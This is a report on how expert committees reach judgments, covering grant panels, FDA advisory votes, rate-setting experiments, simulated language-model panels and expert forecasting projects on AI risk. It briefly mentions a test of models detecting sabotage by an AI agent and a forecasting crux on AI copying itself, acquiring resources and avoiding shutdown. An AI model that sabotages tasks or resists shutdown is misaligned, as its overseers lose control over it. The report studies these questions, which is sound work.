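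Teamwork may also help less the further ahead people forecast. In the second year of the tournament, trained team members beat trained people working alone by 0.08 in the last week of a question, when there was fresh news to share, but by only 0.02 in the first week. Ferreiro and colleagues found that errors began to fall steadily only about two months before a question's deadline. A forecast for 2050 is made much further ahead than any of these were.

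## Records of working expert committees

Members of working committees have to consider their reputations, their colleagues and sometimes a watching public, unlike most people in experiments and forecasting contests. Their records show whether laboratory patterns also appear among professionals, but these committees rarely find out whether they were right. For example, a funding agency never learns what researchers would have discovered in the projects it rejected.

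Most committee records therefore show how closely the members' judgments agree, but few show how accurate those judgments are. Disagreement can still reveal a mistake, because if two panels reach opposite verdicts on the same application, one must be wrong.

### Grant-review panels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research on the advice of panels of scientists. Three reviewers read each application closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9. At the meeting they announce their scores, the whole panel discusses the application, and the three then announce their final scores. The other members score privately, but any who score outside the three reviewers' range are expected to say so. The panel's result is the average of all the final scores.

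Real NIH review meetings are confidential, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (*‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, 2017) staged four mock meetings. They divided 42 experienced reviewers into panels of 8 to 12 and gave the panels the same pool of 25 real cancer-research applications, with the names disguised. Most reviewers who answered a survey afterwards rated the meetings very similar or identical to real ones. Carnes and Pier (*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, 2017) report the agreement between scores on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

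| Scores compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers, before the meeting | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel, after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels, after discussion | −0.05 |

Discussion moved the four panels' scores further apart, although Pier and colleagues had predicted it would bring them closer together. The researchers link this to remarks about what a score ought to mean, like the one in their paper's title. NIH does not define the difference between an "exceptional" application and an "outstanding" one, so each panel has to work out its own standard.

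In the DeGroot model, agreement can rise within panels while falling between them. Suppose that three reviewers' scores have independent errors with a variance of 1. If the scores count equally, the panel's average has an error variance of 1/3, and the typical gap between two such panels is about 0.8 points. If each panel instead reaches a consensus in which one reviewer has 80% of the influence, the variance is 0.66 and the typical gap grows to about 1.15 points. Both panels are now unanimous, but each panel's score is less reliable than a plain average of its members' first scores.

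Discussion also moved groups apart in the Buenos Aires experiment, but Navajas and colleagues averaged across several groups, whereas a grant application usually goes to only one panel. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council tested a remedy in a randomised trial by having two independent panels score the same fellowship applications. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that this made funding decisions more reliable.

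Two features of the NIH study make its figures look more dramatic than they are. The scoring rules push members towards the range that the three reviewers announce, so some of the 0.67 comes from procedure rather than persuasion. The applications were also all fairly good. Sixteen had won funding at the first attempt and the other nine after revision. Reviewers find it harder to agree on the order of similar applications. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that earlier studies found agreement between 0 and 0.50, several of them using only a narrow band of applications, while analyses of the full range gave about 0.6. The low figures are therefore better evidence that reviewers can't tell very good proposals from good ones than that they can't recognise a bad one.

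Other panels show much the same thing, with one exception. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which two panels, with 30 reviewers between them, judged the same 65 applications, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable. Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, studied fellowship committees in which two members scored each proposal using a detailed guide before the whole committee discussed and rated it. The committee's ratings were no fairer or more effective than the two members' scores. The exception is the European Union's Marie Curie programme, where three experts assess each proposal separately and then agree on a score. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among the separate assessments and between those and the agreed score, so discussion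 had little disagreement to remove.

Panel discussion changes the outcome for few proposals, but it can decide a large share of the awards. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Suppose an agency has 100 proposals and money for 20. If discussion moves 12 proposals across the line, six gain an award and six lose one, so discussion decides six of the 20 awards. None of these studies shows whether the proposals that gain funding this way are better than the ones they replace.

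*Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes the panel most like a mixed panel on AI, in which patients and other interested parties joined scientists to review proposals for a national funder's first round of awards. Only 13 of the 25 top-scoring proposals after the second phase had been in the top 25 after the first. All types of reviewer seemed to agree more after discussion, and scientists' and non-scientists' final scores were close. In surveys and focus groups, however, participants described a hierarchy among reviewers, and we can't tell from the scores whether the agreement came from learning or from deference.

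### Drug committees and the end of voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts about its hardest decisions on new medicines. Members receive the same briefing documents, question the company and the agency's staff, discuss the product in public and vote on set questions. Until the summer of 2007 they voted aloud, one after another. Since August 2007 they have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. The agency made this change to stop early votes from influencing later ones. It kept the votes public because, under FDA guidance, each opinion should be "identified with that expert".

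Three teams compared votes from before and after the change. Urfalino and Costa (2010) closely read a small sample of transcripts for *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*. Newham and Midjord (2021) analysed 10,466 individual votes for *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou used the records of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016 for *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*.

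| Study | Questions voted on | Unanimous, voting in turn | Unanimous, voting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 121 | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord | 813 | 48% | 29% |
| Chan and Markou | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

The samples overlap, so the three findings are not independent. When Chan and Markou adjusted for differences in the products, questions and committee members, the fall in unanimity shrank to about 12 percentage points. Unanimity still clearly became rarer, which matters because the FDA follows 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of divided ones.

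Following earlier voters can be reasonable. Newham and Midjord estimate that a member's own reading of the evidence is wrong about 20% of the time. Suppose a member starts from even odds and her own reading favours no, but three colleagues have already voted yes, each relying on a separate, equally reliable reading. The odds in favour of yes are then 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 16 to 1, so she should vote yes. But the agency learns nothing from her vote about what she saw in the data, and if the next member counts it as a fourth independent opinion, he will be too confident.

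Newham and Midjord used a statistical model to estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that 9% of votes differed from what the member would have chosen alone. On a committee of 12, that is about one vote per question. Temporary members were more easily swayed than regular ones (55% against 38%). Many votes were unanimous even after the change, so members probably agreed mostly because they had read the same evidence.

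Chan and Markou give a different explanation for much of the drop. Members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons have less need to question them beforehand. After 2007, the share of questions that members put to a named colleague rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, speaking time became more equal, and the words used in meetings covered a wider range of meanings. This wider range accounted statistically for about half of the fall in unanimity, but the direction of cause is uncertain because disagreement may itself widen a discussion. If discussions did change, some of the agreement that Newham and Midjord's model counts as herding may instead have come from narrower discussions.

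The transcripts complicate both accounts. Urfalino and Costa found that the share of votes with a majority of at least 75%, including unanimous ones, hardly changed (69% before and 71% after). Large majorities seem to have stopped turning into unanimous ones. Urfalino and Costa also found only 15 cases of members openly switching their votes. Ten of these came when a committee voted again on the painkiller Bextra, after a member had complained about the number of abstentions. In another case, a member switched from no to yes because colleagues had voiced the reservation behind his no, so he was responding to their reasons as well as their votes.

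*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that members of one medical-device committee who spoke later were more often in the minority, whether or not they voted in turn. This is not strong evidence against herding, because the study left out unanimous votes, where the last voters are most likely to have gone along with the rest.

Voting aloud also let members change the question. In 2005 a joint committee voted 17 to 15 that the painkiller Vioxx could return to the market. Four of the 17 attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Urfalino and Costa count these four separately, giving 13 in favour, 15 against and 4 for something the agency had not asked about. After the reform, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1%, perhaps because members could no longer qualify a yes.

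### Did the drug committees become more accurate?

Unlike grant panels' decisions, drug committees' recommendations can sometimes be checked against later events, because a harmful medicine may lose its approval or gain a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label. Chan and Markou traced 215 drugs that the committees had recommended and the agency had approved.

| What happened after approval | Voting in turn | Voting together |
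|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received a first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Received a stronger boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

This is the best evidence on accuracy in any of these committee records, and it favours simultaneous voting. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so the improvement did not come from rejecting more drugs. But the difference in withdrawals is based on 11 drugs, and chance would produce a gap that large in the same direction about one time in ten. There has also been less time for problems to appear with newer drugs. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant.

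That fall has another possible explanation. Before the change, 39% of the approved drugs carried a boxed warning from the start, and afterwards 53% did. Chan and Markou take this as a sign that committees had become better at spotting risks, but the FDA decides what goes on the label, and critics had been accusing it of laxity since Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004. The FDA also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest around the same time. Every committee changed its voting method on the same day, so there are no unchanged committees to compare them with. Nobody can count the drugs that committees wrongly turned down, because those drugs seldom reach patients.

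Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, use a model of FDA committee meetings from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how often committees approve bad products and reject good ones. They estimate that seven of 15 committees make the correct recommendation more than 80% of the time and four do so less than half the time. Each of those four is very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones but does badly at the other, mainly because of how it weighs the two kinds of mistake. The model also implies that shortening deliberation would usually make recommendations worse. Deliberation here means questioning the company's and the agency's presenters, and the model assumes that members have no private information to share. They infer whether a product was good from what people said and how they voted, not from what later happened to patients, so the accuracy estimates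 depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

### Interest-rate committees

Central banks publish their committees' votes, but nobody can rerun an economy with a different interest rate. Alan Blinder and John Morgan therefore used a computer-simulated economy in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005). Princeton students set its interest rate, alone in some games and in groups of five in others, and tried to keep inflation and unemployment close to their targets after a hidden shock. Groups scored higher than individuals and did not wait for more data than individuals did before acting. In a later experiment, Blinder and Morgan found that groups with an appointed leader did no better than groups without one.

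In *Committees versus Individuals* (2005), Clare Lombardelli, James Proudman and James Talbot repeated the comparison with students at the London School of Economics. Committees of five again did better than individuals. Part of the gain came from outvoting members who played badly, which taking the median of members' separate choices would also achieve without a meeting. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute the rest to players learning from each other's choices of interest rate.

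These experiments measure accuracy, since the computer program determines the result of each decision. But the players were students who saw the results of each move almost immediately, and the experiments mainly compared groups with individuals, not with an average of individuals' independent estimates.

Committee transcripts show how members behave when they expect the public to read their words. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its rate-setting meetings with a five-year delay. Most members had not known that the transcripts existed. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that less experienced members conformed more but also seemed to prepare more thoroughly.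 The researchers judged the second effect stronger. Neither study can show whether the committee set better interest rates as a result.

### How close these committees are to a panel on AI

Drug committees, like panels on AI, mix different kinds of expertise, with physicians sitting alongside statisticians and patient representatives. Grant panels share AI panels' lack of feedback, so a panel can keep its own standard for years without noticing. A panel that rates AI risks as "severe" or "moderate" could easily do the same. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, which analysed 39,280 review reports, found that reviewers varied widely in how much attention they gave to each official criterion, and raises particular concern about panels that combine disciplines.

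An AI panel is less like an FDA committee in other respects. An FDA committee starts from one set of trial results and answers a narrow question about one product. An AI panel has no equivalent of the trial, and its members may disagree about which evidence is relevant. The FDA also wants members to arrive with open minds, whereas many AI experts have already published forecasts. They may be less likely than a temporary committee member to follow the previous speaker, but also to change their minds for a good reason. Some of these experts work for the companies whose products they would be judging. Drug committees have the same problem, and ten of the 32 experts who voted on Vioxx and Bextra had financial ties to drug companies.

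Only the organisers of the grant studies gave the same cases to separate panels. Anyone convening experts on AI could do the same, without waiting until 2050 to see what happens. If two panels of similar people read the same briefing and one settles on 10% and the other on 40%, at least one is off by 15 points or more, whatever probability is right for both and however united its members feel.

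## Simulated panels of language models

Researchers can put the same question to several separate panels faster and more cheaply with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, than with people. They can rerun a discussion hundreds of times, choose which facts each member has, and build a group from copies of a single model. They can also ask a member for its answer in a separate query that the other members don't see.

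### Forecasts before and after an exchange of reasons

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had resolved after the models' training data ended. Groups of three models made separate forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others contained three copies of one of these models. The members of a group either all received the same background facts or each received a different part of them.

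The score was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. A 90% forecast scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. The table gives the average score of each group's median forecast.

| Models | Facts | Before | After | Probability of a change this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 1.7% |
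| Different | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 18% |
| Identical | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 14% |
| Identical | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 72% |

The improvement of 0.020, or 4%, is small, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It is also the only significant result of four, and adjusting for multiple comparisons would raise its p-value from 1.7% to about 7%. A second attempt alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because identical models also had one and didn't improve.

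Schneider and Schramm had expected discussion to be more useful when the facts were divided among the models. But before any discussion, models given all, some or none of the facts forecast about equally well. Since the facts did not improve individual forecasts, the experiment could not test whether pooling them helps a group.

### Small models in a chatroom

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) adapted the Buenos Aires procedure for three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered alone, then exchanged messages of about seven words until they agreed, for up to ten rounds. The researchers compared each group's agreed answer with the average of its members' first answers.

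| Task | Did discussion beat averaging? | Most accurate single model, compared with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Counting disks in a jar (14 photographs) | Yes | Google's, better |
| Judging whether a conference accepted a paper (100 papers) | Yes | Anthropic's, better |
| Detecting sabotage by an AI agent (25 cases) | Yes | Anthropic's, no clear difference |
| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup (44 events) | Yes | Google's, better |

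In the jar task, discussion reduced the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.195 to 0.164. Only this task included groups whose members saw each other's numbers without talking, which helped, but less than discussion did. Nobody tested whether reading each other's reasons would have helped as much as talking.

Panels of three copies of the same model, tested on the jars and the papers, showed no gain. There was also nothing to gain on 25 further records in which the AI agent had behaved well, because the models had hardly suspected it initially.

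In three of the four tasks, the average of one model's separate answers beat the discussing groups. But an organiser could not easily have picked the right model beforehand, since Google's was the best at football and the worst at detecting sabotage. On the World Cup, the groups did about as well as a real-money prediction market, although the models had only the team names and no recent news. With 44 events, a modest difference between the groups and the market would have been hard to detect.

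Running more copies doesn't replace variety. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n voters is worth when their errors have a correlation of γ:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ)

A thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 between them are equivalent to about ten independent voters. Relatedly, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that a formula trained to combine several models' forecasts tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others'. The formula's weights had almost no relation to each model's individual accuracy.

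### Hidden profiles without people

HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles, is the strongest recent test of whether language models pool unshared facts. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave it to 15 models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, a group must choose where to evacuate. Everyone knows that a bridge leads to a well-supplied city, but only one member knows that the water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water.

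The table shows the percentage of correct choices. People worked on three of the tasks.

| Members | Before discussion | After discussion | Alone with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, all tasks | 8% to 22% | 30.1% | 80.7% |

The low scores before discussion are partly a result of how the tasks were selected. Li and colleagues chose most of the tasks by keeping only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. The low scores after discussion are more informative, and they varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67%, while some models that scored well when given all the facts gained almost nothing from discussion. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the average may understate how well current models would do.

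Li and colleagues then changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another model summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| All members disclose everything at once | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, members aren't told that their facts differ. Each member twice offers one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, members summarize the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain.

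Full disclosure nearly solved the problem, so these models failed mainly because they did not mention what they knew. But the students who chose a pilot mentioned enough facts on average to identify the best candidate, and most groups still chose someone else. A procedure that only brings out facts should therefore help people less than it helped these models.

Models also go along with a majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each model for a public statement in every round and for a private answer in a separate query. They counted a model as withholding dissent if its earlier private answer differed from the majority's but it publicly stated the majority's. In their mathematical model, a small correct minority can win over a group only if the rate of withholding is below

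γ ÷ (γ + a)

Here a is how often a model that withholds dissent also changes its private answer to match. The net correction rate, γ, is how much more often models that see dissent switch to the right answer than away from it. If γ is 0.3, the limit is 37.5% when a is 0.5 and 75% when a is 0.1.

The benefit of discussion shrank as groups moved further above their limit. Models withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. But preventing withholding altogether increased the benefit of discussion for only one of four models. Models that reason at length before answering often dissented openly but also readily adopted the majority's answer.

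Panels of models can also do better when members share facts instead of only probabilities. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe two members checking an order. One knows which connector the customer wanted, and the other knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally common types, each member can only say that the chance of a match is 50%, and they learn nothing by exchanging those percentages. If they name the connectors, they know whether the two match. In 60 harder cases of this kind, the best formula for combining the models' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the facts gave 60.

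Chu and Shen also gave one model a long table and told another which entry mattered. Under a tight limit on message length, groups answered correctly in all 100 cases when the second model could request the entry, and in 74 when the first had to send as much as would fit without being told which entry mattered.

### A Delphi panel made of one model

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced both the experts and the coordinator of a Delphi study with language models. They gave each of five copies of a model a role, such as malware analyst or threat-intelligence specialist.

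To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid some AI systems' scores on cybersecurity tests and asked panels to estimate them from the other scores. The estimates of the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. But these panels answered only once, without feedback, so the result does not show whether the Delphi rounds helped.

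Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts:

- On how far AI would help someone develop malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 17.
- On ransomware, the models came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts, such as the number of attackers.
- On how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. By 2300, the two models' own medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

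Agreement between the models and a human panel does not show that either is right. The ice-sheet study also came out before the models' training ended, so it could have been in their training data. The finding most relevant to panels on AI futures is that the models' estimates differed most from people's on distant dates and open-ended quantities.

Giving one model five roles produced little variety in the estimates. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and 0.5 after feedback, while estimates from the same role on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. An organiser who saw only the final range from a one-model panel would think the estimate much more certain than it is.

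### What carries over to human experts

These experiments are most useful for testing whether a procedure is sound in principle. If facts get lost in a format even when every member follows instructions and has unlimited patience, they will probably get lost when people use it too. The experiments support choosing members with different knowledge, letting them question each other, and having them exchange facts before anyone votes. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cautions that hidden profiles matter for artificial agents because facts scattered among members are not yet available to the group, not because the agents share a human bias.

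The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over to human panels, because a model has no career or working relationships to protect and doesn't get tired in a long meeting. Researchers can tell it to act as a loyal economist, but its answer then reflects how people write about economists, and nobody's reputation depends on it. The withholding that Mansuri and colleagues measured shows that conformity can occur without these pressures, but it doesn't show how much they would add.

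Copies of a model are also more alike than any two people, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The failure of groups of identical models is therefore weak evidence about how, for example, five economists who have read different books and worked on different problems would perform as a panel.

### Models as aids to human panels

A language model can also help people hold a better discussion, but two large trials on hidden profiles had different results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o prompted quiet members and kept a list of pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more facts, out of 30, than groups without help. But only 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, a difference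 that could be due to chance. If the groups with the model had chosen by counting the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have picked the best city.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with 138 groups of three people choosing a job candidate. In some groups, GPT-5 summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too early. The model was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the model and 32.6% of groups without it. Whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to accuracy, though people preferred the shared messages.

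Differences between the tasks may explain much of the contrast. In the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. In the later trial, each member's facts favoured a different one of three candidates, so one member already leaned towards the right answer. Disagreement of this kind had also helped the students choosing a pilot. Participants in the later trial knew exactly how to identify the best candidate and earned a bonus only if everyone in their group chose correctly. Groups with the model were more often unanimous, so some of the gain may have come from settling disagreements rather than learning new facts. Even with a shared assistant, groups mentioned on average only 2.3 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate.

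An organiser could also ask panellists for private notes before the meeting, then have a model list the facts that appear in only one person's notes. In the invented panel on office work, the list would include the insurers' upcoming rule and the delayed chip factories, and the experts could question the sources for both. Neither trial tested this, and a panellist with confidential information might not be allowed to share it with a commercial model.

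Summaries can mislead by leaving facts out. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Omitting either fact could change the decision, even if everything in the summary is true. In the paper's tests, mostly on small models, keeping the rarest facts helped only when those facts were the useful ones. The models that made the final choice also gave extra weight to facts labelled as known to many members. In the classic hidden profile, removing or shuffling those labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. A panel's summary should therefore link to the full list of facts and leave out how many people mentioned each one, unless those people learned it independently.

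### One assistant for every panellist

Advice from a model can make individuals more accurate. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024) found, in an experiment with 991 people, that access to an assistant improved forecasts by 24% to 28% compared with a weaker model that gave no forecasting advice. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates helped. But if all panellists consult the same assistant, its mistakes become a shared bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes such advice as a new form of social influence, because many people privately consult a single source that seems authoritative. Forbidding discussion before the first estimates would not prevent this influence.

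Suppose ten panellists estimate a percentage. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20 points and no shared bias. All ten then consult a model whose answer is 20 points too high, and each moves their estimate halfway towards it.

| | Expected individual error | Expected group error |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the model's answer | 200 | 110 |

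Each panellist can expect to become more accurate, but the panel's average becomes much less accurate. The spread of their answers also halves, which makes the panel look more certain. If the organiser instead hid the model's answer from the panellists and averaged it in as an eleventh estimate, the expected group error would be about 36, slightly lower than without the model.

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) found in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* that showing language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. An organiser can therefore collect panellists' estimates before they consult a model, record which model each person uses, and keep the model's forecast separate from theirs.

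Giving panellists different models should also help, but different models can still make the same mistake. In the ransomware study, one simulated panel ran on OpenAI's model and the other on Anthropic's. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five panellists in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

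## Recorded deliberations about AI futures

Only a few projects have recorded human experts' estimates of AI's future both before and after the experts exchanged views. One is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised. Philip Tetlock runs the institute with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg.

### The persuasion tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, biological weapons and other sources. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on one of these threats. One of its forum posts, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

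Karger described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together and could revise again.
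4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

Participants also explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Nobody can yet reward accuracy about the year 2100, so the institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

The table shows the median forecasts at the end of the tournament.

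| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year before 2100 | 25% | 2% to 3% |
| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |

Four months of discussion did little to shape these figures or narrow the gaps between them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even among the most active participants, few changed their minds.

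The two groups agreed more closely on some questions than on others. Their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive differed by 14 years, but their estimates of the chance that AI would kill everyone differed by a factor of about eight. They gave almost identical chances, about 0.004%, of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Karger concludes that the experts were not simply inclined to give higher probabilities to every rare disaster.

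The order of the stages should have favored polarization in teams of like-minded people in the second stage and convergence in mixed teams in the third, both of which earlier sections described. The small overall change rules out a large, lasting effect of either kind, although shifts in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out.

The discussion may have been too thin to change minds. In comments on the institute's announcement, one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. He also never got to know his team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls.

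### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a much more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement, parts of which have long worried about AI.

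For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The first two rows of the table show each side's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other rows are derived from those figures.

| | Before | After |
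|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Mean of the two medians | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of the two medians' odds | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The gap shrank by 20% when measured in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. The discussion may have caused little of even this small change, since many participants did not attribute their revisions to arguments they heard during the project. The choice of formula for combining the participants' estimates into a single figure would have affected the result far more than the eight weeks of argument did. The mean was about six or seven times as high as the geometric mean of odds, both before and after the discussion.

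The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that events could begin to settle the dispute. One of the best they found should narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 1.2 points.

Another leading crux was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that they gave it only about a 1% chance. These figures imply that a sceptic who held them would lower her estimate from 0.1% to about 0.09% if 2030 arrived without the finding. She is therefore almost sure that the answer will barely change her estimate.

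The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Common topics of debate, such as AI's economic effects over the next few years, were weak cruxes for both groups.

On some long-range questions, the two sides nearly agreed. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future: the median concerned participant said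 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

The institute concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. That seems right, but the two kinds of forecast cover different outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, about 19 times their 0.12%. They must either expect most of the danger to come later or be thinking mainly of outcomes less severe than existential catastrophe, such as a large decline in human wellbeing.

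### Three rounds with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. In September 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated the risks, and they could revise their ratings in October and November. Before each revision, they saw histograms of everyone's ratings, the anonymous written reasons for them, and summaries of those reasons. 214 people completed all three rounds.

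Saeri and colleagues publish the final ratings without comparing them with the first round's, so their results don't show how much the experts changed their answers. The data are public, but two features of the study would complicate any comparison. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Also, 58 people left before the end, and if they held unusual views, their leaving could have reduced the spread of the ratings without anyone changing their mind.

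The experts' final ratings still varied widely on some questions. They reached the study's threshold for consensus in 81% of cases where they rated a group extremely vulnerable to a risk, compared with 14% of cases where they rated it moderately vulnerable. Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% (more than 50% according to the supplement) to match the median exactly. The scale may have increased agreement at the top, because experts who would have gone above 5 had to give the same answer as those who meant exactly 5.

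When estimating severity, the experts differed most over the chance of a catastrophe, which the study described with examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, they put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% if nobody took extra precautions. This figure is not comparable with the tournament's, because the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths.

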